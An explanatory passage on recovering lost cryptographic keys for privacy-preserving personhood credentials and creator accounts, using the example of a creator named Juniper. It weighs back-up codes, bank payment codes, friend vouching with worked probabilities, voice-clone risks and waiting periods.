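People lose phones and the keys stored on them, so any system that relies on keys needs a way to recover from a loss. Privacy makes this harder. If an issuer of personhood credentials deliberately keeps no record of who holds which one, it can't easily tell which credential to cancel when someone reports a loss. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes, separate hardware tokens, or expiry dates short enough that the holder soon gets a new credential anyway. Recovery mustn't be too easy, though, because a thief can also claim to have lost a key.

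A platform in a dispute between two accounts has more evidence to use, because it has hosted one of them for two years. Juniper's published videos can't settle the dispute, since the stranger can download them. Unpublished material is better evidence, such as the longer recording from which she cut a video, but AI can now produce a plausible one. A draft she saved on the platform's servers in 2024 would therefore be stronger evidence than a file she sends during the dispute.

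Payment records are often even better. If the platform has paid the same bank account since 2024, it can send that account a few cents with a random code in the payment reference and ask both women for the code. Juniper can answer without the stranger learning her legal name. A violent partner who can see her bank account could answer too, so the platform should let her opt out of this test in advance. Creators who have never earned anything on the platform would need another method.

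When she opens the channel, Juniper could also choose people to vouch for her later. Suppose she names five friends, and the platform lets her replace a lost key if three of them confirm the request. If each friend has an 80% chance of confirming a request from the real Juniper and a 10% chance of confirming one from an impostor, about 94% of real owners would succeed, compared with fewer than 1% of impostors. Confirmation from a single friend would be much weaker evidence, because the real owner would be only eight times as likely as an impostor to get it.

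Those figures assume that the friends make mistakes independently. An impostor with a good clone of Juniper's voice might fool all five with the same story, so they should call her back on a number they already have or ask about something she has never discussed online. Choosing friends who don't all know one another also helps. Someone who keeps her pen name secret from everyone she knows may have nobody to ask, but she could leave a sealed backup code with a lawyer instead.

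When these sources disagree, a trained person such as a trusted referee could weigh them. The platform could also send a warning to every address it has for the account, then wait a week before accepting a new key, so that the real owner has time to object if the request came from a thief. Meanwhile, it could keep the channel online but hold its payments and block changes to its name.
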